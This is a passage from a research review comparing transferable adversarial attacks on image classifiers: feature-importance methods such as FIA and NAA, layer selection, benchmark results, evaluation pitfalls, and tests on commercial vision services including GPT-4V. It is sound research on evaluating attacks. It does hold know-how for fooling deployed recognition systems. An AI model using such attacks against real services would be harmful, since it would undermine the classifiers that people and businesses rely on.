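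For vision transformers, NAMEA does use gradient size, but to adjust channels instead of layers. It aims to reduce channels whose gradients are smaller than average, multiplying each by

tanh(|(g − φ) / σ|)

where g is the size of the channel's gradient, and φ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over channels. As printed, the formula reduces channels just below the average the most. A gradient 0.1 standard deviations below the mean keeps about 10% of its size, while one a full standard deviation below keeps 76%. The formula therefore does not consistently favour channels with larger gradients.

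NAMEA transfers well. With plain iterative updates, it fooled eight convolutional victim models 51.0% of the time on average, compared with 42.3% for the best competing ensemble attack. But this result reflects the whole method, including the masking and the way it merges gradients, so it is only weak evidence of which layers matter.

### Attacking several layers at once

*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* tests whether a single best layer is enough by extending the Feature Distribution Attack, which trains small classifiers on the surrogate's feature maps. The new attack sums the same loss over up to five layers, with equal weights. A second version also includes the cross-entropy loss at the surrogate's output.

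Inkawhich and colleagues chose the layers by greedy search on held-out images, adding at each stage the layer that helped most. They did this once for ResNet-50, with DenseNet-121 as the victim, and once with the two networks swapped. They then used the same layers against other victims. These are the targeted success rates, in per cent, against a VGG-16 that played no part in the choice:

| Intermediate layers attacked | ResNet-50 surrogate | ResNet-50, with output loss | DenseNet-121 surrogate | DenseNet-121, with output loss |
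|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 | 24.9 | 20.6 | 32.7 |
| 2 | 22.9 | 37.2 | 26.3 | 40.5 |
| 3 | 26.1 | 41.6 | 26.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 30.7 | 42.8 | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| 5 | 31.0 | 43.5 | 44.4 | 48.0 |

Each figure averages over 75,000 attacks, so sampling error is small. Without the output loss, attacks using five layers succeeded more than twice as often as attacks using one, but the gains were uneven. On DenseNet-121, adding the third layer made no improvement, while adding the fourth raised the success rate by more than 16 points. A layer's value therefore depends on which others the attack already uses, and a ranking that scores each layer separately cannot show this.

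The output layer transfers poorly on its own but helps when combined with an intermediate layer. A targeted MI-FGSM attack, which uses only the output, succeeded 1.5% of the time from ResNet-50 to VGG-16. Adding the output loss to an attack on one intermediate layer raised the success rate by 11 points. Inkawhich and colleagues had expected some benefit because features at the best intermediate layer correlate only weakly with the surrogate's output. An attack on that layer alone therefore often fails to produce the target label even on the surrogate. All of these attacks ran for ten steps, though, and attacks on the output improve considerably with more steps.

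Attacking several layers helps less in untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success. An attack on one intermediate layer of ResNet-50 made VGG-16 misclassify 86.6% of the images. Adding a second layer raised this to 91.5%, and further layers added at most 1.5 points. Adding the output loss to the single-layer attack lowered the error rate to 80.9%. Naseer and colleagues likewise found little benefit in attacking several layers with the untargeted NRDM attack. A single well-chosen layer may be nearly enough for untargeted attacks such as FIA, but not for targeted ones.

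Results can also vary within one layer, as they do for *NAT* depending on which neuron it disrupts. A poor result at a layer may therefore mean that the attack disturbed the wrong features, even if the layer has transferable ones. This makes it hard to separate the quality of the layer from the quality of the feature weights in a layer sweep.

### What a proper test would need

A proper test would measure how well perturbations from each layer transfer, then compare the results with a gradient score computed on the surrogate alone. The score has to be scale-free, since rescaling a layer changes its raw gradients but not how its perturbations transfer. Reasonable candidates are the sum of absolute activation times gradient, each feature's gradient times its standard deviation, and the channel-pruning score that compares well across layers. Testing several would be best, since they can rank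 layers differently.

Each score would also have to do better than simple alternatives. Many properties of a network change steadily with depth, so a score could correlate with transfer only because it tracks depth. Useful baselines would be a fixed rule, such as attacking the layer two-thirds of the way through, and the last-peak rule of the Intermediate Level Attack, which already chooses a layer using only the surrogate. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* reports that the last-peak rule chooses an optimal or near-optimal layer. To be worth using, a gradient score would have to match this rule or take less compute.

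The test would need many surrogates as well as many victims. If a surrogate's curve has the same shape for every victim, then four surrogates with three victims each are closer to four independent observations than to twelve. Suppose each surrogate has ten candidate layers and a prediction counts as correct if it is the best layer or one of its two neighbours. Random guessing would be right 30% of the time, and it would be right for at least three of four surrogates about 8% of the time, so a few matches on familiar networks would be weak evidence.

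The sweeps described here all use convolutional surrogates or point-cloud networks, so it would be useful to test plain vision transformers too. Each transformer block adds its output to the same running set of vectors, which keeps the same shape and a shared scale throughout the network. This makes comparing gradient sizes between layers much less arbitrary, so gradients have a better chance of predicting which layer transfers best than they do in VGG-16.

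The choice of layer also has to be independent of the final results. One could design the score on some surrogates and victims, fix it, and test it on others. In their multi-layer study, Inkawhich and colleagues partly do this by choosing layers against one victim and reusing them against the rest, but they keep the same surrogates.

The results should include both a rank correlation and the gap in transfer success between the layer that the score selects and the best layer in the sweep. The gap would show how much an attacker loses by relying on the gradient. ILPD worked almost as well at many layers of ResNet-50 as at its best one, so a score could rank those layers badly and still lead to a good attack. If a sweep had one sharp peak instead, a score that ordered most layers correctly but missed the peak would be of little use.

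## How importance-weighted attacks compare under common tests

Most of the success rates given so far for FIA, NAA and their successors come from the papers that proposed them or from papers proposing rival methods. Several teams have since tested these attacks under common settings, where the gains are often smaller and the rankings less stable.

### The 2026 benchmark

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests feature-level attacks crafted on ResNet-50 against seven other standard networks and five defences, with the usual perturbation budget of 16/255. One defence is an adversarially trained model, one averages predictions over random noise, and three clean the image before classifying it.

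The benchmark's own averages include the surrogate, which most attacks fool almost every time. Some of these averages also do not match the individual rates. For example, FIA's thirteen rates average 41.0%, but the printed average is 38.6%. The table below therefore averages the individual success rates, in per cent, and leaves out the surrogate.

| Attack | 3 convolutional networks | 4 transformers | 5 defences | All 12 victims |
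|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| FIA | 59.1 | 24.7 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| NAA | 52.8 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 36.9 |
| Random Patch Attack | 82.7 | 52.2 | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| ILPD | 81.8 | 60.6 | 45.5 | 59.6 |
| P2FA | 93.2 | 69.5 | 48.8 | 66.8 |
| BFA | 90.4 | 73.5 | 52.3 | 68.9 |
| DRA | 96.5 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 85.8 |

FIA and NAA beat MI-FGSM by only three to four points. The Random Patch Attack, P2FA and BFA, which build on FIA, beat it by 24 to 36 points. ILPD and DRA do not weight features by the logit's gradient. Wang and colleagues conclude that FIA's weights are crucial to transfer and that better weights explain much of the later progress. But the attacks also differ in other ways. P2FA, for example, moves the features in several steps.

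### Why FIA's lead shrank

The choice of victims partly explains this. Wang and colleagues' original FIA paper used only convolutional networks as ordinary victims. In the benchmark, which gives a separate rate for each victim, FIA leads MI-FGSM by 9.5 points on the convolutional networks, 1.9 on the transformers and 0.2 on the defences. FIA does slightly worse than MI-FGSM against ViT and PiT.

But FIA's lead over MI-FGSM also shrank on victims that appear in both tests. In the original paper, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, FIA led by 28.1 points on Inception-v3 and 18.7 on VGG-16. In the benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it led by 2.8 and 13.3 points. The networks' trained weights may also differ, because the benchmark recommends newer ResNet weights, which were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust.

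The remaining explanations are the choice of surrogate, the choice of layer and the implementation. The benchmark cannot distinguish between them because it tests FIA with only one of each.

An earlier set of results from the same software, *TransferAttack* by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2024), suggests that the choice of surrogate affects how the attacks compare. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, FIA averaged 28.2% over seven networks and four defences, compared with 35.8% for MI-FGSM. On the four transformers that both tests share, FIA scored nearly eight points lower than MI-FGSM. However, the two tests used different photographs, so the surrogate may not account for all of the change.

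FIA can also do well on ResNet-50. In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used ResNet-50 as the surrogate against Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19. They attacked the second of ResNet-50's four groups of blocks, the same group that FIA's designers chose in ResNet-152. FIA and NAA did best of five feature-level attacks, while the Activation Attack did worse than a plain iterative attack. Zhao and colleagues attribute the Activation Attack's poor result to its use of a feature loss alone, but this can't be the full explanation, since FIA and NAA do the same.

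The Random Patch Attack differs from FIA mainly in its masks and number of copies. In its own paper, it beat FIA by at most about eight points on any ordinary victim, but in both sets of results from the *TransferAttack* software, it leads by about 21 points on average. New masks alone seem unlikely to produce such a large gap. The software may attack a worse layer with FIA, or run it with worse settings. Running both sets of masks at the same layer in the same code would test this.

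### FIA and NAA change places

The NAA paper reports that NAA beat FIA whenever the surrogate and target networks differed. The supplement to *Improving Feature-Level Adversarial Transferability via Diversity Attribution* reports the reverse. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, FIA's average success rate is 84.2% and NAA's is 70.3%, counting the surrogate as a target. FIA leads on each of the five other networks by 12 to 18 points. On a second set of three transformers and four adversarially trained models, FIA averages 48.2% and NAA 35.3%.

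A larger comparison suggests that the attacks' ranking depends on the surrogate. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, built TA-Bench, in which each of ten networks serves in turn as surrogate and victim. It uses 100 steps, a budget of 8/255 and 5,000 photographs that every victim classifies correctly. They report the victims' accuracy after the attack, so the success rate is 100% minus that accuracy.

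These are average success rates, in per cent, without the surrogate:

| Test | Surrogate | Victims | FIA | NAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 benchmark | ResNet-50 | 7 networks, 5 defences | 36.2 | 36.9 |
| *TransferAttack* | ResNet-18 | 7 networks, 4 defences | 28.2 | 45.0 |
| Diversity attribution supplement | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 5 networks | 82.2 | 67.3 |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 9 networks | 31.5 | 29.7 |
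| Li and colleagues | VGG-19 | 9 networks | 28.1 | 21.6 |
| Li and colleagues | ViT | 9 networks | 23.9 | 35.0 |

The TA-Bench results are the most informative about FIA and NAA because Li and colleagues tuned each attack separately for each surrogate. FIA did better with ResNet-50 and VGG-19 as surrogates, and NAA did better with the other eight, which include four transformers. With a plain iterative update, NAA averaged 27.4% over all ten surrogates, compared with 19.9% for FIA and 8.4% for I-FGSM.

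The diversity attribution supplement probably does not understate FIA, whose rate there is eight points higher than in the original FIA paper for the same surrogate and victim architectures. NAA may have been run with an unsuitable layer or setting, since it fooled even its own surrogate only 85.3% of the time. The 2026 benchmark shows a similar rate, 84.7% on ResNet-50, while in *TransferAttack* NAA fooled ResNet-18 99.5% of the time and transferred much better. But a low rate on the surrogate does not prove that the setting was bad. In the ResNet-18 test, ILPD fooled the surrogate only 70.6% of the time but had the highest transfer rate of any feature-level attack.

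The supplement's method, which averages gradients over more varied alterations of the image, did best. It averaged 90.6% on the five other networks, compared with 84.1% for the Random Patch Attack.

### How much the weighting contributes

TA-Bench offers some evidence that gradient weights are useful. NRDM, which maximises feature movement without weights, averaged 8.4%, no better than I-FGSM and well below FIA and NAA. But ILA++, which takes its direction from the path of an earlier attack instead of the logit's gradient, averaged about 20%, the same as FIA.

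Li and colleagues then replaced the plain iterative update with a much stronger one that, at each step, adds noise to the image, drops patches of the perturbation, resizes, pads and shifts the result, and applies a form of momentum. This update averaged 57.6% on its own. It averaged 57.4% when combined with NAA and only 45.9% when combined with FIA. On ResNet-50, where FIA had been the best of ten methods, adding FIA lowered the average from 64.3% to 61.8%.

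The original FIA paper reported large gains from combining methods. For attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, adding FIA to PIDIM raised the success rate from 70.5% to 87.8%. PIDIM alters the image in fewer ways and ran for only ten steps. The results may differ because 100 steps with varied alterations already suppress much of what is specific to the surrogate, leaving little for FIA's averaging to remove.

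A control experiment in TA-Bench makes this explanation more plausible. Li and colleagues tested three other attacks that also average gradients over altered images, although their designers attribute their success to other mechanisms. Each did worse than a simple attack that used the same kinds of alteration and the same number of gradient computations. TA-Bench did not include this control for FIA or NAA, so it remains unclear how much of their advantage comes from averaging.

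Intermediate-layer attacks that do not weight features by the logit's gradient can also be competitive in the 2026 benchmark. ILPD, which shrinks the feature displacement before computing the loss, averages 59.6%, slightly above the Random Patch Attack and far above FIA and NAA, but below P2FA and BFA. In the ResNet-18 test, ILPD averages 50.3%, compared with 49.6% for the Random Patch Attack.

Changing the surrogate has a much larger effect. The Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA) fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better match those of the data distribution. In the benchmark, DRA averages 85.8% over the twelve victims, compared with 33.1% for MI-FGSM on the ordinary ResNet-50. Its advantage is especially large on the defences, where it averages 82.3% and BFA averages 52.3%. Fine-tuning requires training data and extra computation, but an attacker could then also apply feature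 weights to the fine-tuned network.

DRA's advantage also depends on the test. In TA-Bench, it scored 51.5% with the plain iterative update, compared with 12.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The stronger update raised the ordinary network to 64.3% but lowered DRA to 48.9%. Another way of refining the surrogate, sampling several versions of its weights, reached 72.9%. The gains from a better surrogate and a better update are evidently not additive.

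Transforming the input can be even more effective than DRA. OPS, which combines random image transformations with random perturbations and does not target a feature map, averages 90.4% over the benchmark's twelve victims. Wang and colleagues caution against direct comparisons between such different kinds of attack, because an attacker can combine them. The benchmark also doesn't equalise computation, and many of the strongest attacks calculate gradients for many copies of the image.

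### Unequal comparisons

The number of altered image copies an attack uses per step can change its ranking. When Zhao and colleagues gave five input-transformation attacks the same number of copies, the oldest, which randomly resizes and pads the image, beat all the later ones by a large margin. FIA's supplement gave competing attacks more steps, but this does not always help them. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, momentum attacks converged within about ten steps and sometimes transferred less well after that.

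In *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) argue for giving each method the same running time instead of the same number of steps. Some attacks can then complete more steps and succeed more often. For FIA, the running time would include computing the weights, but later steps would take less time because they backpropagate only from the chosen layer.

Weak baselines can make progress look larger than it is. In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks did worse than older methods of the same kind. Suya and colleagues strengthened an older query-based attack by adding surrogate models, which overturned a newer paper's claim to have surpassed it. *TransferBench* (2025) criticises evaluations of multi-surrogate attacks for neglecting the choice of surrogates and robust victims.

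Tuning settings on the victim models is a particular problem for importance-weighted attacks. The FIA paper tunes the masking rate on them, and the diversity attribution supplement tunes several settings on them at once, including the strength of the added noise.

Li and colleagues reduced this problem by tuning on 500 separate photographs. They still tuned against the networks they later attacked, but they also tested 15 networks not used in tuning and reached largely the same conclusions.

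Some details of the test make attacks look more effective than they would be in practice. The FIA and NAA papers resized images for the victim but left out the cropping that many deployed classifiers use. In TA-Bench, restoring each victim's usual processing raised average accuracy against I-FGSM from 86.2% to 87.8%. Wang and colleagues also recommend saving perturbed images as ordinary image files before testing, because some studies use pixel values more precise than such files can store.

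Attacks with the same pixel cap can differ greatly in how visible their perturbations are. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, every transfer attack was more visible than a plain iterative attack. An attack may therefore transfer better partly because it changes more of the image, and success rates alone are not enough to detect this.

### Tests on commercial services

In laboratory tests, the victim model usually shares its classes and training data with the surrogate, but a commercial service may share neither. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested attacks on image-recognition services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. For each of two tasks, object recognition and gender classification, they tried 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack, applying each to 200 images.

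The attacks did poorly on average, though some combinations consistently succeeded. Single-step attacks beat iterative ones, and no surrogate architecture was best overall. The total size of the perturbation predicted success better than the largest change to any pixel, so two attacks with the same pixel cap may not be equally strong.

Mao and colleagues tested nine attacks, none of which weights intermediate features. Their object-recognition surrogates also learned only ten classes, so the results do not show how well FIA or its successors would work from a full ImageNet network. More recently, *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) reported that its attack, L2T, outperformed existing methods in tests that included Google Vision and GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. L2T learns which image transformations to combine at each step. In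 the 2026 benchmark, it averages 74.5% over the twelve victims, compared with 68.9% for BFA, the best of the importance-weighted attacks.
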